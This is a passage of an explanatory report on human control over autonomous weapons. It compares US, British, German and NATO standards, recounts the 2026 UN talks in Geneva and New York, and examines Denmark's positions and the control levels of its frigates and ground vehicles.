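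Castellanos-Jankiewicz has a point about the proposals, because a rule requiring human control sets out a state's duty, but victims also need to know whom to hold responsible if the state ignores it. He wants enforceable obligations for states that deploy unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that develop them. Under the state obligations, a victim's family would not have to prove what any particular soldier was thinking.

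He goes further and calls the human soldier who makes a deliberate choice an increasingly "obsolete legal fiction". The Zaporizhzhia case does not really support this, since people appear to have chosen the petrol station deliberately. The swarm near Bakhmut supports it better, although there too somebody chose the area and launched the drones.

Company liability would also need careful limits. Nvidia describes its Jetson Orin computer as a consumer product for students, developers and start-ups, and says it does not sell it in Russia, though buyers there can get it through resellers. A rule that held the weapon's developer liable would cover the Russian firm that turned the computer into a targeting system, but a Ukrainian family would have little chance of collecting damages from that firm. Nvidia would be easier to sue, but it had much less to do with the attack.

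## What have other states and the UN agreed on human control?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each state decides how much human control to require beyond the general law of war. The United States, Britain and Germany have written their own standards, and NATO has agreed on principles for all its members. Judging by what is public, none of them requires a person to approve each attack.

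| Who | What it promises | Must a human be in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No |
| Britain (2022) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | No |
| Germany (2026) | Human control within a responsible chain of command | Not in the parts that are public |
| NATO (2021) | Clear human responsibility and "appropriate human-machine interaction" | No |

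### The American review

The United States deliberately uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it said that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and the function in question. It added that an operator who approves a computer's suggestions by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. A captain who studies the air traffic before switching on a Phalanx, however, has used her judgment even though she controls none of the shots.

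Since "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, much depends on who checks it. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined first by the under secretary for research and later by the one for acquisition. Among other things, they check that the design meets this standard. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

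- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend manned bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other unmanned craft, again only against objects (an exemption added in 2023)
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

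Phalanx in automatic mode falls into the second group. A munition like Harpy, which searches for its own targets, would need both reviews, as would a weapon that selects people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, in cases of urgent military need. A developer can therefore avoid the senior review by keeping a human in the loop, or accept the review and build a weapon without one.

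The update the White House ordered in June 2026 does not seem to have appeared yet, so these rules probably remain in force. The Department has resisted outside limits. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons, the Department classed it as a supply-chain risk, Deutschlandfunk reported in May.

### Britain's "context-appropriate" involvement

In June 2022, Britain dropped its requirement that a weapon understand higher-level intent to count as autonomous. It now considers it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement by British campaigners, welcomed both changes but complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The policy does not mention the operator's understanding of what will trigger a weapon, limits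 on how long and how far it may search, or whether it may fire at people.

The vagueness allows weapons with a human on the loop. The British policy paper gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to open fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human can react.

In June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The 2022 formula does not require that humans always choose targets, so the officials may have meant internal rules or current practice, which can be stricter than the published policy.

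Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, gave the government's latest public position when he answered a question in parliament after the Geneva conference in November. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, he promised context-appropriate human involvement and said that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force. He also said that any use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. His answer is compatible with both the 2022 policy and the change officials were considering in June, since setting a weapon's search area is also a form of human involvement.

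### Germany and NATO

The trade news service Security.Table obtained the German defence ministry's guidelines and made parts of them public. The reported passages, described earlier, assign human control to a chain of command. They would allow a commander to set the rules and a weapon to choose targets under those rules, although the unreported parts may be stricter.

A paper by the research service of the German Bundestag looks for a more demanding test and lists five criteria for effective human control: people must understand the system, be able to predict its behaviour, monitor it and intervene effectively, and someone must be responsible for the result. The paper is advice to a member of parliament, so it doesn't bind the ministry.

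In October 2021, NATO's defence ministers agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability is the most relevant to human control. It requires appropriate interaction between humans and machines, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by switching the system off. This comes close to requiring a human on the loop, but the principle doesn't explicitly require a person to switch the system off. A munition without a data link might meet it by shutting itself down.

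The principles are a political commitment and apply only to AI. They therefore do not cover a land mine, or a gun that follows simple fixed rules, even if it operates with no human involvement.

### From eleven principles to a common text

The wording on the chain of command is older than the German guidelines. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one, states should ensure accountability by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Another requires humans to remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under a third, interaction between humans and machines may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so even a decision by the designer might count as human involvement.

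In 2023 the parties asked their group of governmental experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026, but the official date is Friday the 4th because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

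According to an automatic United Nations transcript from the last day, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designer intended. A Patriot battery therefore seems to be covered even when its crew has chosen the mode in which they must order each launch. He also said that a weapon is autonomous if it makes its own choice within a class of targets, but not if soldiers have identified the group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. This is nearly the same line that the Pentagon draws for semi-autonomous weapons, and it leaves the same problem when a swarm has been sent against a tank formation that has scattered.

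The group agreed that control and human judgment are needed to ensure compliance with the law, and it specified measures for exercising them. The word order may matter because, read narrowly, it would allow some of the control to come from the machine's own limits. A few hours before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Yet when in den Bosch presented the result to the parties a week later, he spoke of "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

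One measure in the draft was an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters. A munition programmed to attack tanks could not add lorries to its targets, but it could still select which tank to hit. Another measure was the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, which is hard to guarantee without a communications link.

Before the adoption, Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a human has authorised. Other states don't have to accept this reading. But the text is entirely about weapons that attack without a human approving each attack, so it is hard to read it as requiring that approval. The elements therefore don't require a human in the loop.

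### What the last night cost

Two days before the end, in den Bosch circulated a draft that many delegations could accept. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Swiss delegate called it a minimum and warned that diluting it further would jeopardise the whole package, and Brazil said wholesale deletions would be untenable. In den Bosch had already dropped a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened existing duties.

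Further deletions followed anyway. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered all international law. The group blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. Reuters also reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

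NATO's principles, which the United States had accepted, contain three of those four deleted terms. Some delegations in Geneva objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. They may have been less concerned about the idea behind the terms than about it becoming law. In den Bosch's summary suggests that part of the idea survived as a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

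The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted the text to go further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank rarely loses its military character, whereas the civilian bus in the ICRC's example is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers and may be full of civilians again when the weapon finds it.

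### Votes in New York, a compromise in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

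The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, received 164 votes in favour, with five against and eight abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2026 totals are almost the same, even though the request has become much more demanding. The 2023 resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views in a report. The opponents have changed, however. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the five in 2026, while the United States did not oppose the first resolution.

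General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the votes in New York had no direct effect on the CCW, where 128 parties decide by consensus. The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven parties (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

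Julien Thöni of Switzerland, the conference president, told reporters that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument. The parties compromised by agreeing to "develop" one, in the wording of Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or to "elaborate" one, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form. The instrument could be a binding protocol to the convention, but the mandate does not commit anyone to that, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains.

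Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, so the conference failed by his standard. It still moved the talks forward a little, because the group's task is now to write an instrument instead of listing elements. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

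### Is a new treaty needed?

Supporters of a treaty argue states should agree on limits before armies depend on these weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. They want a protocol that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Austria's delegate told the September meeting states need legal clarity, and that many national interpretations could undermine the law. The UN human rights office fears that weapons which target people will reach armed groups and criminals unless states ban them.

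Russia argued the opposite case most clearly at the same meeting. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He expected autonomous weapons to make the law easier to respect. Russia, too, considers human control important for compliance, but would let each state decide the "forms and methods" of that control. The United States also prefers national guidelines. Britain used to consider existing law sufficient, but has now joined a process that will examine whether to codify or develop the law.

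Both sides agree that existing law applies and that humans must have some control, but they disagree about who decides how much control is enough. Russia holds that the state using the weapon decides, and that other states can object only if they think a particular attack was unlawful. The advantage is that a state can adapt its rules to different situations, such as missile defence or an attack in a crowded city. But this also allows a government to call almost any arrangement human control.

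Under existing law, the guilt of those who planned the Zaporizhzhia strike depends on why they chose a petrol station, but their reasons would hardly matter under the Red Cross's second proposed rule if the drone counted as autonomous. A petrol station is not military by nature, so nobody could lawfully send such a drone to look for targets there.

A treaty that only repeated the September elements would change much less. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects an existing obligation, and that the references to control and judgment set no new standard. If most governments read a binding protocol that way, it would mainly give states a common vocabulary. The instrument's content may therefore matter more than its legal form, although campaigners and diplomats have argued mostly about its form.

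Supporters of a treaty also have to decide which states they want it to include. Before the conference, the coalition Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as another possible forum for negotiations. No single state could veto a treaty there, and during the Geneva conference the coalition counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. Those countries could adopt stricter rules than the CCW will, but the rules would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join.

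## What has Denmark said about human control of weapons?

Denmark told a UN meeting in 2015 that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. Since then, it has mostly spoken on the issue jointly with other states, while Danish researchers have pressed it to say more. As of December 2026, the government does not seem to have published a comprehensive policy explaining what meaningful human control means for particular weapons.

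### The statement of April 2015

Denmark first spoke about autonomous weapons on 13 April 2015, when the CCW's second informal meeting on the subject opened in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), puts Denmark first among the states, right after the European Union. Its Nordic neighbours made their first statements earlier, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), an account of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: Sweden in May 2013, Norway in May 2014 and Finland in October 2014.

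Susanne Rumohr Hækkerup, the Danish ambassador for disarmament, gave the statement. Human Rights Watch quotes the statement's main demand, that "all use of force must remain under meaningful human control", in an August 2020 survey of countries' positions. Denmark still wanted to find out what type and degree of human involvement would make the use of any weapon compatible with international humanitarian law.

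The Danish wording is compatible with two readings, so it does not settle whether a frigate captain could switch her ship's defences to automatic mode. The first is that people must control each individual attack, as the organisation Article 36 asked. Someone on board would then have to be able to follow and stop every engagement, which a salvo of fast missiles may not allow. The second is that control in the "wider loop" is enough, as the Dutch government held a year later. The captain's own decision to switch on the system would then suffice, and she could perhaps even launch a munition like Harpy.

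Denmark's position was common at the time. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate expressed interest in meaningful human control. France called the concept "too vague", and the United States referred to its own policy on human judgment. Croatia and Chile went further than Denmark. Croatia said that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control should not be unthinkable, and Chile suggested a new protocol to the convention. According to Human Rights Watch, Denmark had still not supported a ban by 2020.

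Denmark's statement on human control left it more freedom than a ban on fully autonomous weapons would have, because the statement was political and did not define control. Wareham argues that a duty to keep meaningful human control and a ban lead to the same result, since the duty requires control and the ban prohibits weapons without it. That would be true if both were treaty rules that used the same definition of control.

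### The 2017 report and the minister's reply

On 24 February 2017, the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen published *In, On, or Out of the Loop?*, a report by Gary Schaub and Jens Wenzel Kristoffersen on what Denmark would need to decide for its own forces. The report sorts weapons by their sophistication, from automatic to autonomous, and by the human's role. In its terms, a man in the loop controls the weapon directly, a man on the loop manages it, and a man out of the loop supervises it.

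The last verb is surprising, because supervision usually means that a human is on the loop. Schaub and Kristoffersen may have meant supervision in a broader sense, in which officers set the limits of an operation and are accountable for it even if nobody can interrupt a particular attack.

Their main argument supports this reading. In an announcement, *New Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), the Centre quoted their view that policy should develop "technological systems and institutions whose procedures and command structures maintain meaningful human control". They were most concerned about selecting and engaging targets with lethal force. Control therefore depends on the orders an operator receives, the people she can call and the officers who check her work, as well as the button she presses. This resembles the Dutch idea of the wider loop, and the report's sources include a legal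 study by Mark Roorda on how NATO's targeting process could keep autonomous weapons under human control.

The approach usefully covers the people who can address poor training or a missing radio, two of the faults that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. But it also risks letting an army cite its procedures as a defence when nobody has looked properly at the target.

In September 2016, Danish F-16s took part in a coalition air strike in Syria that was meant for Islamic State but killed Syrian government soldiers. No machine chose the target, and the pilots and planners worked within an established targeting process, which did not prevent the mistake. The Centre for Military Studies lists several press articles on the strike among its report's sources, including one about an investigation that blamed mistakes and "confirmation bias", the tendency to look for evidence that supports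 what one already believes.

Schaub and Kristoffersen found that Denmark, like most other advanced democracies, had no comprehensive policy on weapons with autonomous functions. They suggested that decision-makers consider a defence planning mechanism, a regular procedure in which officials would first settle principles and general policy. The procedure could then cover how Denmark acquires, integrates and uses such weapons, and what command and control they need.

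A hypothetical purchase shows what the mechanism might change. Suppose the army wants to buy a loitering munition that can either wait for an operator's approval or attack without it. Without a general policy, the buyers compare range and price, the lawyers check whether the weapon is legal, and a commander in the field chooses the mode. Even if they all do their jobs properly, nobody has to decide whether Denmark wants a weapon that picks its own targets.

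Under the mechanism, the ministry might decide in advance that an operator must approve any attack on people. The buyers would then ask for a data link that can resist jamming, and the army would decide who may change the mode and train enough operators to check the targets. The American system of senior reviews is similar, but it starts before a weapon is developed. A small country that buys most of its major weapons from abroad would usually have to ask these questions when choosing what to buy.

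The engineering magazine Ingeniøren ran two articles on the day the report came out. According to their headlines, which the Centre lists, Denmark lacked a policy on autonomous weapons, and the defence minister, Claus Hjort Frederiksen, thought that a Danish policy on combat robots must wait. Schaub presented the report to the Ministry of Defence on 14 March. Danish parties set defence priorities in agreements that last several years, so the agreements of January 2018 and June 2023 would have been natural occasions to take up the proposal. Neither seems to have led to a comprehensive policy.

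At about the same time, Lang and Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) gave the government more far-reaching advice. Shortly before formal UN talks began, they concluded in *Who is afraid of the killer robots?* that Denmark should support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, or similarly strict regulation. They were concerned with weapons that leave humans entirely out of the loop. Their proposal covered what Denmark should ask of all states, while Schaub and Kristoffersen's covered how Denmark should make decisions for its own forces, so the government could have followed either without the other.

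### An empty seat, then a return

Denmark was not there when the formal talks opened in Geneva in November 2017. Human Rights Watch (2017) called the country "noticeably absent" and recalled its earlier support for meaningful human control. DIIS's policy brief *Four reasons why Denmark should speak up about lethal autonomous weapons* (13 March 2018) noted that Norway, Sweden and Finland had attended the meeting, while Denmark had neither attended nor contributed money.

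Denmark had, however, taken part in the informal meetings of 2015 and 2016. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis, 2020), from Harvard Law School, also lists joint Nordic statements to the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019. Norway's ambassador gave the 2017 statement on behalf of all five Nordic countries, six weeks before the meeting that Denmark missed. A joint statement is weaker evidence of Denmark's own position than a national one, because five governments had to agree on the wording.

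Other small European states had explained their views in more detail by then, although many were provisional. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) collected these views for the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Norway had no final legal definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but it used the term for weapons that search for, identify and attack targets, including people, with lethal force and without an operator intervening. It excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of time and space. This would probably exclude a ship's gun that fires only at approaching missiles, but it would be much harder to exclude a munition that searches a wide area for hours.

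Finland was more cautious and said that nobody could know whether future systems could comply fully with the law. Switzerland proposed a definition that covered partial as well as full replacement of a human in the use of force. Kayser and Denk's collection shows that a government could contribute a provisional definition or a question about the law, so the lack of a finished policy would be a weak excuse for Denmark's absence.

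Denmark returned to the CCW meetings on the subject in 2018 and attended again in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch. Lewis lists a spoken Danish statement to the formal expert group. The DIIS brief came out about four weeks before the group met in April 2018, but that does not show that the researchers persuaded the government to return. From 2018 Denmark also had to help pay for the meetings, which gave it another reason to attend.

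### What Denmark has agreed to since

The Danish government's national strategy for artificial intelligence, published in March 2019, was a civilian plan with four priority areas: healthcare, energy and utilities, agriculture, and transport. The positions Denmark has accepted on weapons therefore appear mainly in texts it shares with other countries.

In 2019 the parties to the CCW, including Denmark, endorsed the eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. In 2021 Denmark's defence minister and the other NATO ministers agreed on the alliance's principles for military AI. Denmark has also endorsed the US-led political declaration of 2023 on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for states to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and control, and to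 be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

| Text | Who made the commitment | Must a human approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in Geneva, 2015 | Denmark alone | Depends on what "meaningful" means |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | All parties to the CCW | No |
| NATO principles for military AI, 2021 | All NATO members | No |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Denmark and the other states that endorsed it | No |

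The statement Denmark made alone is the oldest of the four and potentially the strictest. The later texts add useful duties, such as keeping the ability to deactivate a system, but Denmark could fulfil all of these duties with a human on the loop. In some cases it could probably fulfil them with the human out of the loop, if a commander had set the limits and the weapon could shut itself down.

Denmark's recent position at the UN has to be inferred mainly from what it did not do. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution supporting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and five voted against. Denmark was not among the five and, given the number in favour, probably supported the resolution. At the review conference in Geneva a month later, it was not one of the seven parties that proposed negotiating binding rules, but it did not block the compromise either.

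These facts are consistent with Denmark quietly wanting a treaty or being content with a political declaration. Lewis notes that EU statements may also reflect Denmark's views. But like the Nordic statements, they are common positions and do not specify which modes of control a Danish officer may use.

Denmark's silence has become more unusual over time. In 2017 the Copenhagen researchers still grouped Denmark with most advanced democracies. In 2023 the Centre for Military Studies' legal report *International Humanitarian Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* found that Denmark, unlike its core allies, had "largely been silent" on these weapons and had offered no policy position on their future use. By then Britain had published its standard of context-appropriate human involvement and the United States had updated its Directive. Germany's guidelines followed in 2026.

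Even without a published policy, Danish soldiers must follow international humanitarian law, and commanders can restrict a weapon's use through rules of engagement, which are usually secret. A Danish captain may therefore know exactly when she can use a weapon's automatic mode. But members of parliament and voters have no public standard to compare her orders with, and those orders can change from one mission to the next.

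### Advice about software that proposes targets

More recent advice from the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), also covers non-weapon systems, specifically software that would help Danish commanders make decisions. It uses Israel's Gospel and Lavender as case studies and describes the technology's potential, but also warns of automation bias and reduced human control.

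If a Danish officer had to approve each attack that such software proposed, a human would be in the loop. But if she checked targets as hastily as the Israeli officers described to +972, Denmark would fall far short of the meaningful control it called for in 2015.

The 2015 statement was about "all use of force", so it covers this case. A policy written only for weapons that select and engage targets would not cover it, and the planning mechanism proposed in 2017 for weapon systems with autonomous functions might not either. The warnings about automation bias suggest that a Danish policy should also set conditions for the people who use the software. It could require a second source of information for each target. It could also require a record of how often officers reject the program's proposals, since a long run of approvals may mean either that the software is excellent or that the officer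 has stopped checking.

The University of Copenhagen's *Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons systems in Danish weapons reviews* recommends that Denmark review and adjust its framework for the legal checks it carries out before adopting a weapon. DIIS had already urged Denmark in 2018 to join international calls for stronger checks. Denmark can reform its own checks without waiting for a treaty.

### Should Denmark speak early or wait for its allies?

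DIIS (2018) made the fullest case for speaking early. It first argued that if Denmark had to help pay for the UN meetings but stayed away, it would get "payment without representation". This is a rather weak reason, because Denmark owes the money whether or not it attends. It only shows that taking part would cost little extra.

The argument about rules is better. DIIS pointed out that Danish forces will sooner or later meet autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and Denmark's closest allies were already developing them. If Denmark does not take part in writing the rules, other countries will write them, and those rules will affect Danish soldiers. The CCW decides by consensus, so a small state has more formal power there than in most negotiations. Denmark can block a text that the United States and Russia both want, but it would need allies and good drafting to get a rule of its own adopted.

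DIIS also hoped that Denmark could help to prevent an arms race and show moral leadership. The hope of preventing an arms race seems optimistic, because the Pentagon had earmarked $18 billion for research and development in autonomy and related fields for 2016–2020, and a statement by Denmark was unlikely to change that. Denmark could more plausibly lead on the narrower question of weapons reviews. DIIS suggested that it could draw attention to them, as Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had done for ethical principles at the first formal meeting.

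There is also a practical reason not to delay the policy, which has little to do with the UN. Some safeguards are hard to add after a purchase, so if a minister delays the policy while purchases continue, the suppliers' designs will determine part of it.

The case for waiting starts with the fact that Denmark usually fights alongside larger allies. A Danish frigate might be in a group of NATO ships that all switch their defences to automatic mode when many missiles approach. If Danish policy required a person to approve each shot, the frigate might fire too late and leave a gap in the group's defence. Danish defence already needs new technology to remain relevant to its allies, so a strict national rule could do harm beyond the single ship.

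An early definition can also turn out badly, as Britain's 2011 definition did, and a government that waits can learn from such mistakes. But Britain was able to change its mind, and its definition gave critics something specific to criticise.

In a brief, the Danish organisation Atlant doubts that a ban on autonomous weapons would work. It argues that China and Russia are unlikely to ratify one soon, and that no great military power will dare to ratify first if the weapons are precise, effective and cheap. Private companies are also developing some of the technology, so it may spread to armed groups. Atlant concludes that all countries need a defence against autonomous weapons, and that this defence will probably have to be at least partly autonomous.

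This is a good argument against relying on a ban, but not against having a policy. The need to shoot down a swarm of drones has no bearing on whether a loitering munition should be allowed to choose which soldiers to attack. Denmark could allow defences to fire at missiles and drones under supervision while requiring a person to approve attacks on people. This policy would also permit the frigate's automatic mode. Norway had already moved in this direction in 2017, when it distinguished tightly limited automatic weapons from weapons that search for their own targets.

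Denmark had more reason to wait for its allies when few of them had a position. Now the American, British and German standards all differ, so Denmark would have to choose among them even if it only wanted to follow an ally.

The UN's expert group will work on its new instrument in 2027 and 2028, so Denmark has a reason to choose a position soon. Denmark asked for meaningful human control in 2015, and backing those who want the text to require human control as well as human judgment would be consistent with that. It could back them without deciding on any particular purchase or supporting a complete ban.

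## At what level of control are Denmark's weapons?

Denmark's procurement agency, FMI, has publicly stated that a human always decides whether to fire the machine gun on the Dropla 6×6, a small ground vehicle. For most other Danish weapons, outsiders have to infer the level of control from how the weapon works and what its crew does.

The Centre for Military Studies wrote in the summary of its 2017 report that Denmark owned weapons that function in an automatic, automated or autonomous way. These terms describe how sophisticated a weapon's responses are, so they do not establish what the human does. The table gives the most likely level of human control for each weapon.

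| Weapon | Level of control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ESSM and SM-2 missiles on the frigates | Probably in the loop in normal use, possibly on the loop in an emergency | Inference from the ships' equipment |
| THeMIS and MFP-1 ground vehicles | None when Denmark bought them, because they had no weapons | The agency's description |
| Dropla 4×4 ground vehicle | None on delivery; in the loop if it gets a remote weapon station | The agency's description of its plans |
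| Dropla 6×6, armed version | In the loop | The agency's statement, as the trade press reports it |
| Naval Strike Missile, Joint Strike Missile, Anthem, Alphawing | In the loop if a human chooses the target before launch | Inference from how such weapons are normally used |

### The frigates' air defence

The three Iver Huitfeldt-class frigates carry two kinds of missile against aircraft and other missiles, the ESSM and the SM-2. The SM-2 has a longer range and can protect nearby ships. According to European Security & Defence (2022), each frigate has room for up to 24 ESSMs and 32 SM-2s.

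Two radars and a computer system prepare each shot. According to The War Zone, the SMART-L radar searches at long range, while the APAR radar provides the precise data for aiming the missiles. The combat management system, C-Flex, comes from the Danish company Terma. It collects data from the sensors and from other ships, analyses them automatically and presents them as tracks "with appropriate alert and advice", according to Terma's brochure. The software therefore does much of the finding, identifying and tracking of targets, and can help select them.

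The word "advice" suggests that an operator decides whether to follow it, which would put her in the loop. But a very similar system could send its recommendation straight to the launcher, as Patriot does in automatic mode. There seems to be no public account of whether the Danish frigates can launch missiles this way, or when a captain may allow it. Bode and Watts found that automatic modes are common in air defence, so the frigates may well have one.

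The limited supply of missiles gives captains a reason to approve each launch themselves. In 2018 the US State Department cleared the sale of up to 46 SM-2s to Denmark, or about 15 for each frigate. A captain who lets the computer fire at every suspicious track could run out quickly. Against a salvo of fast missiles, however, she may have only seconds to decide, and protecting the ship matters more than saving ammunition.

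The crew may also keep some control after launch. The SM-2 Block IIIA and the original ESSM home in on radar waves that the ship bounces off the target. If the ship stops sending them, the missile loses its target, which gives the crew a crude way to abandon the attack. The newer ESSM Block 2, which Denmark is also buying, has its own radar transmitter and can finish the attack without the ship's help. Replacing the original ESSM with the Block 2 could therefore reduce the crew's control in the last seconds, even if the procedure for ordering a launch stays the same.

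The word "autonomous" can be misleading in official descriptions of these purchases. Army Recognition reports that the then defence minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, wanted the ESSM Block 2 to strengthen the ships' "autonomous defensive capabilities". He probably meant that a frigate should be able to defend itself without help from other ships. The Danish Ministry of Defence also plans to test "autonomous units" such as underwater drones, but they are for surveillance.

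### Fifteen drones in the Red Sea

On 9 March 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen sent 15 drones towards the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt and other ships in the Red Sea. The Iver Huitfeldt shot down four. According to Naval News' *Danish Frigate Cuts Red Sea Mission Short After Technical Issues* (2024), the frigate could not use its ESSM air-defence missiles for half an hour, and up to half of the shells from its 76 mm guns exploded too early and close to the ship.

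Accounts of the missile failure differ. Naval News' *Danish Chief of Defence recommends abandoning frigate upgrade* describes a software fault in the fire control system that disabled both the SM-2 and the ESSM. Janes describes an error in the ESSM launchers. One launcher failed after the first missile, and the second failed after the crew fired two more. These may have been separate faults. The fire control fault affected all three frigates because they have the same systems, and more than a year later technicians had still not fixed it.

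None of this shows whether the crew approved each shot, though they may well have had time to. The sea-skimming missile in the earlier example covered 30 km in 100 seconds, but a propeller drone flying at 50 m/s would take ten minutes. If the frigate had detected the drones at that distance, an operator would have had an average of 40 seconds for each, even if all 15 had arrived together.

The failures show that having a human in the loop does not ensure that the weapon fires when that person orders it to. The gun's faulty shells are a different problem, because a human may have chosen the right target and still had no control over where the shells exploded.

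### When another ship finds the target

A Danish frigate usually works with allied ships, so the person who approves a launch may depend on someone else's radar. In *Capt. Claus Andersen, Royal Danish Navy*, Lundquist (2020) interviewed the head of capabilities in Denmark's navy command about this problem.

Andersen explained that if two ships detect the same incoming object, both must give it the same track number. Otherwise the group cannot reliably tell targets apart when deciding which ship should fire at which object. Software helps with this decision by evaluating the threats and allocating weapons to them. Andersen considered this task manageable on one ship but quite complicated in a group.

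In the Vincennes disaster, Aegis changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge. An operator on a Danish frigate could similarly approve an attack on "track 4120" while looking at information about a different object. She would still be in the loop, even though she had not assessed the object the missile was fired at.

The navy was also studying the longer-range SM-6 at the time. With this missile, Andersen said, "the shooter doesn't have to be the sensor", so a frigate could fire at a target that only another ship could detect. The Danish operator could still withhold approval, but she would have no radar picture of her own to compare with her ally's. Saying that "a human is in the loop" for such a shot does not specify which human identified the target or whether the person who fired could check the identification.

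### Ground vehicles, first without weapons

Denmark's first trial of unmanned ground vehicles began in January 2026 with eight vehicles. Four are Estonian THeMIS vehicles, which each weigh about 1,600 kg and can carry 1,200 kg of supplies. The other four are British MFP-1s, which weigh 25 kg each and can be carried by one soldier. Defence Leaders' *Denmark Acquires Uncrewed Ground Vehicles for Combat Testing and Modern Warfare* reports that the THeMIS came without additional equipment, but that Denmark planned to mount a light machine gun on it at some point. Polygon Journal's *Denmark Buys Unmanned Ground Vehicles* reports that the MFP-1s were for observation and that the army had set no date for deciding on a larger purchase.

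The three levels do not apply to a vehicle without a weapon, even if it drives itself. Once soldiers mount a machine gun on it, the level depends on who fires the gun.

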